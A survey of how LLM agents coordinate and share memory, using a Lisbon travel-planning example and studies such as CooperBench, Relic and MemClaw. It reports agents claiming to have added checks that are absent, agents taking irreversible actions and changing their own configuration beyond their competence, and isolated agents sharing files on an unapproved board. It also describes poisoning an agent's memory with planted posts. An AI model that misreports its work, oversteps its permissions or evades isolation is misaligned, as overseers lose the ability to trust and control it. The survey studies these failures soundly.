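Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what makes a group a team. Their answer, in *Teamwork* (1991), is a joint commitment that no member can drop privately. Let *p* be the goal (the user attends the conference and is home by noon on the 14th) and *q* the reason for it (she still wants to go). The agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, mutually know that they all want it, and remain committed until

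MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q).

Here MB means that the agents mutually believe something, □¬p means that *p* will never be true, and ∨ means "or". The commitment ends when they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that it has become pointless.

The important case is when one agent learns before the others that the plan has become impossible. Suppose a car repair cuts the user's travel budget to 300 euros, and she says she can't spend more. The cheapest flight and hotel cost 630. The budget agent now believes the trip is impossible, so it no longer has to work toward it, but it must now establish a mutual belief among the agents that the trip is unaffordable. Until then, the booking agent will keep comparing hotels, and the calendar agent may turn down a meeting on the 13th. If the budget agent just stopped approving payments, it would break the joint commitment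 even though it was right about the money.

The same duty applies if one agent learns that the conference is cancelled, which makes the trip pointless. It also applies if an agent is the first to learn that the user has attended the conference and got home on time, which means the goal is reached. However, the definition covers only these three endings. If the budget agent thinks that the trip will *probably* become unaffordable, it has no duty to tell the others, although the user would surely want an early warning. The theory also doesn't require anyone to cancel a room that the booking agent has already reserved, so the agents need a separate rule or plan for that.

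Mutual belief requires each agent to believe that the trip is off, that the others believe it, that the others believe that everyone does, and so on. An entry on a board doesn't achieve this if some agents haven't read it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that agents can't gain common knowledge of a new fact through messages that might fail to arrive. Builders have to settle for a weaker condition, for instance by having the harness put the entry into every agent's next prompt and wait for each to acknowledge it.

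In a military simulation described in Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), a company of helicopters without such duties waited while a scout flew ahead to inspect the battle position. The scout crashed, and the others kept waiting for its message. Tambe's system, STEAM, turned joint intentions into general rules for communication, but had agents weigh the drawbacks of sending each message against the harm of leaving it out. Agents also watched for signs that a teammate could no longer do its part, since a crashed scout can't report its own failure.

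### Plans that are still incomplete

Agents usually have to commit to a joint plan before they have worked out every detail, such as which hotel to book for a trip. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed SharedPlans for such cases in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). In a full SharedPlan, the agents mutually believe in a complete method for reaching the goal, and some agent or subgroup has a full plan for every step. In a partial SharedPlan, the method may have gaps and some steps may not be assigned to anyone, but the agents must be committed to filling the gaps together.

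Grosz and Kraus also distinguished intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. The booking agent intends *to* buy a flight. It doesn't make payments from the savings account, but it should intend *that* the budget agent can cover the whole trip. This second kind of intention rules out spending 800 of the original 900 euros on a comfortable flight. It would also have stopped the budget agent from emptying the account before the booking agent paid for the hotel.

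The two theories complement each other. Joint intentions explain why an agent must tell the others when the goal fails, while SharedPlans describe what the agents must still settle for the plan to succeed. Both were meant as specifications, and a language model that can explain either theory may not follow it.

### Two coding agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can coordinate without being given a plan. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two features that can coexist in one program, and each agent builds one. In 77 per cent of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to adapt to each other.

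Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a separate container and could not see the other's workspace. They could communicate only by sending messages, which appeared in the recipient's prompt at its next step. When both had finished, the researchers merged the agents' changes, used a small model to settle trivial conflicts such as indentation, and ran the tests for both features.

With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

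Agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but made little difference to success. In runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent in the others. But the agents mostly agreed on where each would edit, not on what the code should do. In one case they divided the lines of a file successfully and still failed because they had never discussed the parameter values that both parts needed.

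The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. The table sets their three causes beside the classical theories.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example | What the theories require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announces the code it will insert, and the other works as if that code won't exist | In partial global planning, an agent revises its own plan when it learns of another's |
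| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it finished, but the merged code doesn't contain it | Under joint intentions, an agent keeps its commitment or tells the others that it is dropping it |
| Communication | 26% | One agent asks which of two approaches to use and gets no answer | In SharedPlans, agents settle open parts of the method together |

These percentages are rough because there were only 50 runs, so 42 per cent is just 21 runs. The commitment failures also show a limit of the theory of joint intentions, in which an agent's duty to report depends on what it believes. An agent that wrongly believes it has added the check has nothing to report, and its partner can't see the mistake because it is working on another copy. Khatua and colleagues therefore recommend promises that a partner can verify, such as pasting the exact signature of a new function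 into a message.

Successful pairs already did some of this. They confirmed the division of work on both sides, reserved exact ranges of lines, or offered two fully specified options and let the partner choose. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a pair that did the opposite. One agent warned that its partner would cause a merge conflict by adding both agents' parts of a section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did.

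### Is splitting the work the real problem?

A later version of the study by Khatua and colleagues compared agents with pairs of human developers under the same constraints, with partners able only to exchange messages. The human pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks, and the agents solved 3 out of 10. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Both results suggest that the agents' difficulty lies in coordinating rather than in the coding or in how the tasks were split.

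On 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6 per cent with two to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some of that decline may come from having more features that must all work. If each new agent also added a feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of working, the 68.6 per cent for two agents would imply 57 per cent for three and 47 for four. The observed drop is steeper. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with physical bodies plan tasks together, shows a smaller decline, from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 with four, averaged over all models tested.

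### Newer models on CooperBench

Newer models score higher, but two equal agents still solve fewer tasks than one. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results that the CooperBench team released for GPT-5.5 on all 652 tasks. One agent solved 55.5 per cent, two equal agents 50.5 per cent, and a team with a lead 61.8 per cent. The equal agents could share code through git, so the smaller gap may not be due to the model. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26 and two equal agents 13, the same ratio as in January. Both models are now behind the best available.

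CooperBench's git option, which lets agents fetch and merge their partner's work, brought its own problems. In its report on the GPT-5.5 runs, CooperBench (2026) describes pairs in which each agent pulled the other's changes and both ended up with the same solution, which contained one feature but had lost the other. Teams with a lead mostly avoided this because the lead combined the work. But 87 per cent of the remaining failures in those teams were partial or broken combinations, so a mistake by the lead could ruin work that both members had done correctly.

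Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks unfair, mostly because the tests required something the description didn't mention or left open. In one task, the description named a parameter "compress" but the tests used "compression". Without the unfair tasks, one GPT-5.5 agent scored 66.3 per cent and two equal agents scored 59.1 per cent, so the unfair tasks lowered all the scores but don't explain the gap.

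### When two users give the instructions

CooperBench agents know that they have a partner, but the agents in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) work for different developers and may not know about each other. Some pairs of requests are complementary, so the two parts need a common interface. Others are contradictory, so the obvious solutions clash even though one program could satisfy both developers. For instance, two developers might each want a new option in the same position of a command.

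The table shows, as a percentage, how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. Cost is the price-weighted number of tokens used, relative to one agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Cost | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 1.00 | 86 | 1.00 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 1.18 | 77 | 1.12 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 1.17 | 57 | 1.14 |
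| In parallel, told that a peer exists | 26 | 1.14 | 60 | 1.21 |
| Free messages in a shared file | 20 | 1.42 | 63 | 1.43 |
| Agreed checkpoints in a shared file | 22 | 1.63 | 71 | 1.43 |
| Agreed checkpoints through private inboxes | 32 | 2.23 | 77 | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each also has the other's request | 56 | 2.74 | 83 | 1.31 |

The shared file, a simple board, did no better than private inboxes. The inboxes led by 6 to 10 points, which could be due to chance, and the two methods were almost equal on average across six combinations of open-weight models and harnesses.

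Giving each agent the other's request helped far more than giving it a way to communicate. On contradictory tasks, success rose from 20 to 56 per cent. The agents were also told to solve both problems together, which in effect replaced their individual goals with a joint one. This fits the classical view that a joint plan requires more than exchanging information, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the extra information.

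In 58 per cent of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Some pairs agreed on a correct design in their messages but still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other, or because one changed the quotation marks and variable names in lines that both were editing. In the terms of SharedPlans, the agents had a method for building the features but had not assigned anyone to combine them.

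The simplest remedy was for agents to work in turn, so that the second could read what the first had written. This is slow with many agents, though, and on contradictory tasks the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23 per cent of handoffs. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits raised overwrites from 15 to 30 per cent across all tasks. Agents that saw the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request and replaced them as failed attempts, while agents that didn't see it sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

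### Enforcing what agents agree

If agents break or forget agreements, the harness can enforce them. In Relic, Du and colleagues' system, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule. Once the team adopts it, the harness assigns the responsibilities and can block work that doesn't comply. In one run, repeated failures at interfaces led to a rule that nobody could approve a changed interface without comparing it with the written specification and running current tests. An agent proposed the rule at step 12, the team adopted it at step 21, and the harness first enforced it at step 26. The agents later revised it twice.

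In the most useful experiment, agents with no memory of the earlier work were given a new project. They passed 25.4 per cent of the tests without any inherited rules, 34.6 per cent with the rules as text, and 41.2 per cent when the harness also enforced them. Reading the rules helped, and enforcing them probably helped further, though the uncertainty range for the gain from enforcement is 0.7 to 15.6 points.

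On the 469 CooperBench tasks that Relic's developers, Du and colleagues, judged fair, two equal agents with Relic solved 79.1 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the team with a lead agent. On 616 tasks without that filter, Relic solved 63.0 per cent and the team 63.5 per cent, so Relic's advantage depends on its developers' own audit. In a cleaner comparison on 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Relic solved 28, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs, but only two more than a single agent.

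*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes earlier enforcement. Agents declare what they intend to change, and the system checks whether those changes are compatible. The paper leaves its larger test, on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, to a later study.

### Task lists and ledgers

Commercial tools keep much of the joint plan in a shared task list. Anthropic introduced agent teams in Claude Code in February 2026 as an experimental feature. A lead creates tasks, and its teammates claim them, do the work and can message each other directly. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on others. No agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. For Lisbon, the list might be:

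1. Settle the dates.
2. Choose a flight (needs 1).
3. Choose a hotel (needs 1 and 2).
4. Check the total against the budget (needs 2 and 3).

This prevents the booking agent from choosing a hotel before it knows when the flight lands. Agents also claim work from DeLM's queue and from the tasks marked in CodeCRDT's shared document. All three systems replace Smith's bidding with a simpler rule that gives each task to the first agent to claim it.

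A list like this falls short of a joint plan. If the airline moves the flight to the next morning, task 3 remains "completed" unless an agent reopens it, and nothing in the list requires the agent that notices the change to do so. Anthropic's documentation also warned that teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. Joint intentions are meant to prevent this failure, in which an agent reaches the goal without telling the others.

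The lead can also keep a written ledger. In *Magentic-One* (2024), Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft gave their lead two ledgers. The task ledger holds the known facts, the facts still to find, educated guesses and the plan. After each step, the lead answers a few questions in the progress ledger, including whether the team is going in circles and who should act next. If progress stalls for several steps, the lead revises the facts and writes a new plan. Replacing the ledgers with a simpler lead lowered performance by 31 per cent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistants with tools. LatticeMind's rule for competing plans also triggers replanning, but in response to a conflict in the store instead of a lack of progress.

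### What failed first at Cursor

Cursor first tried to run many coding agents using the shared file with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the company then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. This was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress.

Better file protection couldn't solve this, because the agents had no way to decide who should own a difficult problem. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start further planners for particular areas. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh, which helps keep agents from drifting from the goal. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and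 combined everyone's work, but dropped it because the workers could handle conflicts themselves and the agent caused more delays than it prevented.

With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked for almost a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post, describes a harness that runs thousands of agents. Separating the planning, executing and evaluating roles improved coordination, but there were problems with synchronisation. In the final design, a root planner delegates tasks to further planners and workers.

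Cursor's account is useful because it describes what failed, but it gives no success rates and no comparison in which only the roles changed. The company told Fortune (2026) that newer models stay coherent for much longer, so part of the improvement may have come from the models. Cursor considered the wording of the prompts more important than the model or the harness.

### Anthropic's compiler

Anthropic's experience suggests that a hierarchy isn't always necessary. An earlier problem was that a new session has no memory of the last one. According to Du and colleagues, Anthropic reported that when an agent left half-finished work without notes, the next agent had to guess what had happened. Anthropic's solution included a written list of features, all marked as failing at first, and a progress file that each session updated.

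In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described a larger run in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, for about $20,000. They had no lead agent and didn't message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, chose whatever problem seemed most obvious next, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder.

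This worked while there were many separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single enormous test. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. The agents then hit different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

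The agents could do without a common plan because Carlini had already divided the problem for them through the tests. Cursor used language-model planners to divide the work, which is more flexible but depends on the planners' judgement. The travel agents have no comparable set of tests. They could check that the total is below 900 euros and that the return flight lands before noon, but they would have to ask the user whether she would accept a long journey to save 50 euros, and record her answer where all of them will read it.

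## How does a bad entry spread, and what limits the damage?

When all the agents read the same memory, a wrong entry can mislead all of them. Suppose the booking agent finds an old page on the Lisbon hotel's website and posts that guests can cancel free of charge until 10 November. The hotel has since stopped giving refunds. The calendar agent reads the entry and notes that the user needn't confirm her dates before the 10th. The budget agent reads both entries and records that the 390 euros for the room can be refunded until then. A week later, an agent about to pay looks for the hotel's refund policy and finds three agreeing entries by three agents, all based on the same outdated page.

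*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same path in general terms. An unsupported statement enters another agent's context, where it looks like evidence. That agent repeats it, and it seems more credible each time another agent repeats it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested groups of agents for shared false memories of checkable facts. Nearly all the agents were highly vulnerable, most of all on ambiguous or specialised subjects.

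### One web page and three witnesses

The three entries look like independent witnesses only if nobody can see where they came from. The table adds that information.

| Writer | Entry | What the writer relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Guests can cancel free of charge until 10 November | A page on the hotel's website, two years old |
| Calendar agent | She needn't confirm her dates before 10 November | The booking agent's entry |
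| Budget agent | The 390 euros are recoverable until 10 November | Both entries above |

Suppose that each source is right 90 per cent of the time, and that a refund and no refund seemed equally likely at first. If three independent sources agreed on a refund, the chance that they were right would be

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.9986.

The three entries all depend on one page, so the probability that they are correct is still 90 per cent. An agent that treats them as independent will put the chance of an error at 0.14 per cent and the expected loss at about 50 cents, when the true expected loss is 39 euros. If interrupting the user costs 5 euros, as in the earlier example, the agent should ask her about the refund, but it won't because its estimate of the loss is too low.

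Provenance is the record of who wrote an entry, when, and on what evidence. It prevents this mistake if it includes the last column of the table. The writers' names alone aren't enough, because three different agents did write the entries.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

An agent can also mislead itself in this way over time. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored past tasks with their own answers. For each new task, an agent retrieved one to four similar old ones and used them as examples. The first agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, the second planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

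The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, depending on which of its answers it kept.

| Answers the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known solution | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

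Storing every answer was worse than storing none, and the difference was clear for health records and driving. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer. This helps if the stored answer is right, but if it is wrong, the agent repeats the error and stores the new answer, so it has two bad examples to copy in later tasks.

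In a test of this explanation, the driving agent retrieved the same examples, but with correct answers in place of the stored ones. It did better, and its lead over the ordinary version grew with time when the ordinary version stored everything or only what a language model approved. The lead did not grow under the strictest filter, but that filter stood in for a careful human reviewer by comparing each answer with the known solution, which an agent at work does not have.

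### What an agent reads in the background

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that come from outside. It examines OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents that keep a memory and work around the clock. OpenClaw regularly wakes the agent to check email, news and other sources. These checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so what the agent read in the background could affect its later advice, even if the user never saw it. There is only one agent, but its background checks and conversation share a memory much as two agents would.

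Researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted nine misleading posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted made-up, risky financial services, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. Five agents read the posts. They all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personas, the characters a model is set up to speak as.

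When the user's question came in the same session, agents were more likely to follow the false advice if every comment under the post supported it than if a moderator had posted it. One person with several accounts can write all of those comments, so this is another case of one source that looks like many. When a moderator posted the advice and every comment supported it, the Bold persona followed it in 61 per cent of runs and the Skeptical persona in 17 per cent.

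In the next two experiments, the user asked the agent to save its notes and then started a new session. In one, the agent had read only the misleading post, and in the other, it had browsed a feed where one post in twenty was misleading. The table gives percentages for agents without web search.

| User's request | Saved, single post | Later misled | Saved, one post in twenty | Later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
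| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Direct instruction | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Instruction to review the whole session | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

The user asked for useful notes, and the agent included the false advice without being asked to. The note could also lose its source when it moved into long-term memory, so the agent later presented a stranger's post as its own knowledge. Web search reduced the highest rate from 75.6 to 42.2 per cent, but agents didn't always use it, and some still trusted the post after searching.

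The figures for the mixed feed are more realistic and much lower, but they are rough. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each type of request, so 17.8 per cent would be eight runs. All the results come from one model and the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers later proposed a fix that removes background checks from the session when they have nothing to report, though the checks would still share the session with the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest using separate sessions and recording each note's source, but they didn't test either.

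An attacker with no access to the agent could use this path deliberately by placing false information where the agent is likely to read it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that such an entry may take effect long after the attacker has gone. A filter that examines only the current prompt would then be too late.

### A preference for long answers

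Entries can also pass on habits without containing any false statement. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether an evaluator's preferences can reach later agents through stored examples. One agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open questions, and an evaluator chose which to store. The biased evaluator's score was

E_b = E + αb,

where E is the unbiased score, b measures the feature the evaluator favours, and α is the strength of the bias. In one version the evaluator favoured long answers, and in another it favoured phrases that suggest authority, such as "studies show". A second agent then used the stored answers as examples. Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent whose examples came from an unbiased evaluator. The resulting distance, Γ, is zero if the two behave alike.

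The preference for longer answers spread. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, Γ was 13.2 (95 per cent interval 9.1 to 21.1). Γ fell to 2.0 when a language model summarised the stored answers first, probably because summaries remove most of the extra length. The preference for authority didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. It had appeared to spread in one earlier run, but Liu couldn't reproduce the result.

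Liu also varied the share of biased answers in the store. For length, Γ rose from 1.2 when 20 per cent were biased to 9.7 when all were. The paper reports no safe threshold, but 20 per cent was the lowest share above zero that Liu tested, so a smaller share may still be harmless.

Two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no effect, although Liu ran Claude only once. The size of the effect is uncertain even for the older model. Estimates for a fully biased store without summaries range from 6.8 to 13.2 across the paper's experiments, and the biased answers averaged only eight words longer (298 compared with 290). The study shows that a habit can spread through memory, but it gives little reason to expect this one to spread among current models.

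### Limits on who may read and write

The most direct safeguard is to restrict access. If background checks could write only to an area that the booking agent doesn't read, a false post could not affect a payment that way. PatchBoard similarly lets each agent change only certain fields.

MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents, controls reading. Its developers describe it in Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Each entry records five things:

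w = (a, c, s, t, p),

where a is the agent that wrote it, c the content, s who may see it, t its place in time, and p its provenance. An entry may be visible to one agent, to a team, or to all of a customer's agents, and a separate policy can restrict it further. When an agent searches, the service should first find entries with a similar meaning, then remove those the agent may not see and deal with outdated versions.

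The team also wrote ArgusFleet, a program that tests the running service for four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Searches that returned an entry from outside the agent's permitted area | 72 of 164 |
| Staleness | Searches that returned two current versions of one fact | 0 of 200 |
| Contradiction | Conflicts in which the newer entry replaced the older | 98 of 200 |
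| Provenance | Chains of four entries that the program could follow back to the first, with the right writers | 50 of 50 |

The service leaked entries between groups in 44 per cent of the searches that should have found nothing, because similarity of meaning overrode the group filter. In a separate test, none of 80 searches by agents from other groups succeeded, so the rate evidently depends on the kind of search. The team also found that an agent that knew an entry's identifier could fetch it from another group without permission. They closed this gap the next day, and all 36 forbidden attempts in a new test failed, but the fix did not apply to search.

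Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their own service and didn't compare it with any others. But they published the unflattering results and the test program, which others can use to check the results.

Developers also can't set permissions on a store they don't know about. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

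### Provenance and outdated entries

The perfect score for provenance shows only that MemClaw preserved the sources it was given, because ArgusFleet itself recorded which entry each new one came from. In the hotel example, the budget agent would have to state that it relied on the other two entries. If it didn't, MemClaw would store its entry with no source.

When a newer entry contradicts an older one, MemClaw marks the older one as outdated and links the two. This worked in all 90 test runs where the service had accepted both entries. But a separate filter that blocks near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 entries before MemClaw could compare them. "The hotel gives refunds" and "The hotel gives no refunds" are almost the same text, so such a filter may discard a correction as a copy of the error. Repetitive wording in the test itself caused some of the rejections. The rejections also make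 the staleness result look better than it is, since two versions can't both be current if the service has stored only one.

Errors don't reliably disappear as an agent updates its memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in a single agent's memory, and 80 per cent were still there at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the distorted record in 97 per cent of its wrong answers. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when the memory held nothing else on the subject, but only by 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer. This is a good reason to keep the hotel's web page, or at least a link to it, with the agents' notes.

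Tencent's Team Memory, released in beta in August 2026, lets a team's agents share facts, procedures, documents and maps of code. Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that an item can be private, open to the team, restricted to certain users, roles or agents, or assigned to a single agent. New items are private until somebody shares them, and the system tracks each item's owner, version and status. But Kerner found no documented process for correcting a fact that other agents had already reused, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories. Even if the owner of the hotel entry published a new version, the budget agent might go on counting the 390 euros as recoverable.

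### Quarantine

A system can also quarantine a suspicious entry until somebody has checked it. Liu proposes this but didn't test it. For the trip, the harness could let agents use a statement from an unfamiliar web page to compare hotels, but not to pay for one until the hotel or the user had confirmed the statement.

Quarantine depends on how good the check is. A check of an entry's form, like PatchBoard's, would miss many errors of this kind. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that a language model's judgement is an unreliable substitute. When a model chose which entries to store, the health-records agent scored more than twice as high as when everything was stored, but the driving agent still did worse than with its starting examples alone.

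Removing bad records also depends on the quality of the check. Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that deletes a record if the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. When they judged results against known solutions, the rule raised accuracy on all three tasks, including from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. They attribute such losses to a judge that knows too little about the task, so useful examples are deleted.

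### Deletion that reaches the copies

Suppose the user learns that the hotel gives no refunds and deletes the booking agent's entry. The other two entries remain. Experiments on private information show how much can survive this way. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, summarized its memory, and then deleted the original message. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B still gave it in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. The summary repeated the messages word for word, so ordinary summaries might reveal less.

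Saleh and colleagues then removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt each from the remaining messages, after which nobody recovered a code. The test had a complete record of which messages each summary came from, which deployed agents seldom have. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question how reliably such corrections reach derived facts in practice.

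Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, avoid having to find the copies. Their system, Linera, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of its sources:

k(d) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), s(d)).

Here d is the derived entry, p₁ to pₘ are its sources, s(d) is d's own secret value, and H is a function that mixes them into one key. Once the system destroys a message's key, it can no longer compute the key of anything derived from that message, so even copies in old backups become unreadable. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker who later obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had an independent key, and none with Linera.

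To be sure of catching every copy, Linera treats everything an agent had in its context as a source of what it wrote. It therefore also erases entries that have nothing to do with the deleted message. If an entry has f original messages behind it and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the entry is about

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ.

When the user deletes 1 per cent of messages, an entry based on four messages has a 4 per cent chance of being lost, compared with 63 per cent for one based on a hundred. In the tests, deleting 1 per cent erased 73.0 per cent of derived entries when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. The shorter windows also led to better answers. Truth maintenance has the same problem if agents list everything they read as a reason. These figures suggest that agents can reduce it by reading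 less before each entry. Agents can also rewrite the lost entries from the remaining messages, using one model call for each affected session or window.

The agents could handle a mistaken refund policy without encryption by marking the two dependent entries as doubtful and checking them again. This would need the same record of sources but would erase nothing. Neither method corrects information that has already left the store. If the budget agent has told the user that she can cancel until the 10th, it also has to tell her that this was wrong.

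## Do several agents serving one user share one self?

Suppose the three travel agents all speak to the user as one assistant called Nora. On Monday the user asks for an aisle seat on the flight to Lisbon, and the calendar agent answers, "I'll get you one." On Tuesday she asks whether the seat is confirmed, and the booking agent tells her that it never promised a seat. That is true of the booking agent, but the user has dealt only with Nora, who did promise her one.

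An agent's self-model is its representation of who it is, what it has done, what it may do, and which other agents count as part of it. Agents can share some parts of this model without sharing the rest, so it helps to test each part separately.

### Five parts of a self-model

| Part | A question that tests it | What the travel agents would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and role | Who are you, and what is your job? | All three say "Nora", but each describes a different job |
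| Record of past actions | What has Nora told the user about her seat? | All three find Monday's reply in the shared memory |
| Present commitments | What do you still have to do for her? | Only the calendar agent lists the aisle seat |
| Powers and limits | Can you reserve a seat? | Only the booking agent can |
| Which agents count as "I" | Did you promise her a seat? | The calendar agent says yes, the booking agent says no |

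Here the agents share a name and a record of the past but not their commitments. The booking agent can read Monday's reply and describe it accurately, yet still treat the commitment in it as another agent's responsibility. The calendar agent accepts the commitment but can't fulfil it, so the seat may go unreserved even though every agent knows about it.

One remedy is to forbid such promises. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies promise theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate. The theory includes the rule "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Under this rule, the calendar agent could promise to pass on the request. It could also make a promise conditional on the booking agent promising to reserve the seat. This makes it easy to trace who is responsible, though Nora would sound less like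 a single assistant.

Alternatively, the agents could take on each other's promises without sharing a self. If the seat were part of a joint commitment of the kind Cohen and Levesque described, the booking agent would have to pursue it or tell the others that it couldn't, even if it regarded the calendar agent as someone else.

Sharing every part of the self-model would be a mistake. If the budget agent believed it had all of Nora's powers, it might tell the user it had paid for a room when it had no way to pay. Agents already misjudge their limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, reports that the agents took irreversible actions without recognising that they had exceeded their competence. They could install software and change their own configuration. The study places their actions at level 4 on its scale, but their understanding at level 2.

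### Tests that go beyond recall

An agent might answer all five questions correctly and still fail to act on the answers. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can state its name, role, constraints and goals in separate turns even if they are never all active at once. The booking agent might pass a test of recall by confirming at nine o'clock that it is Nora and recalling at ten that Nora promised an aisle seat, then buy a ticket with a middle seat at eleven.

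*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) distinguishes staying in character and retrieving memories from the stricter condition that an agent's behaviour rests on its own recorded history. In its example, someone asks an agent where it found the best matcha near the Kamo River when it lived in Japan. An agent that has only a character's public profile will readily invent a tea shop in Kyoto. The budget agent could likewise invent an answer if the user asked about a restaurant that the booking agent once found for her, so a fluent answer in Nora's voice wouldn't show that the two agents share a past.

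Memory does affect behaviour, though. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a society in which one agent had a strongly authoritarian persona and scored very differently from the others on personality tests. When the researchers gave an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memories, and gave the authoritarian agent an ordinary agent's memories, both scored between the two originals. This suggests that agents with a common memory would behave more alike but keep some of the differences their personas give them.

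### The "Paul" incident

An always-on personal agent called Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a custom version of OpenClaw, where an automated message called a heartbeat starts each background check. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, its user greeted it on Discord. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and said it couldn't message the user on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its words there, it seemed to become Paul again.

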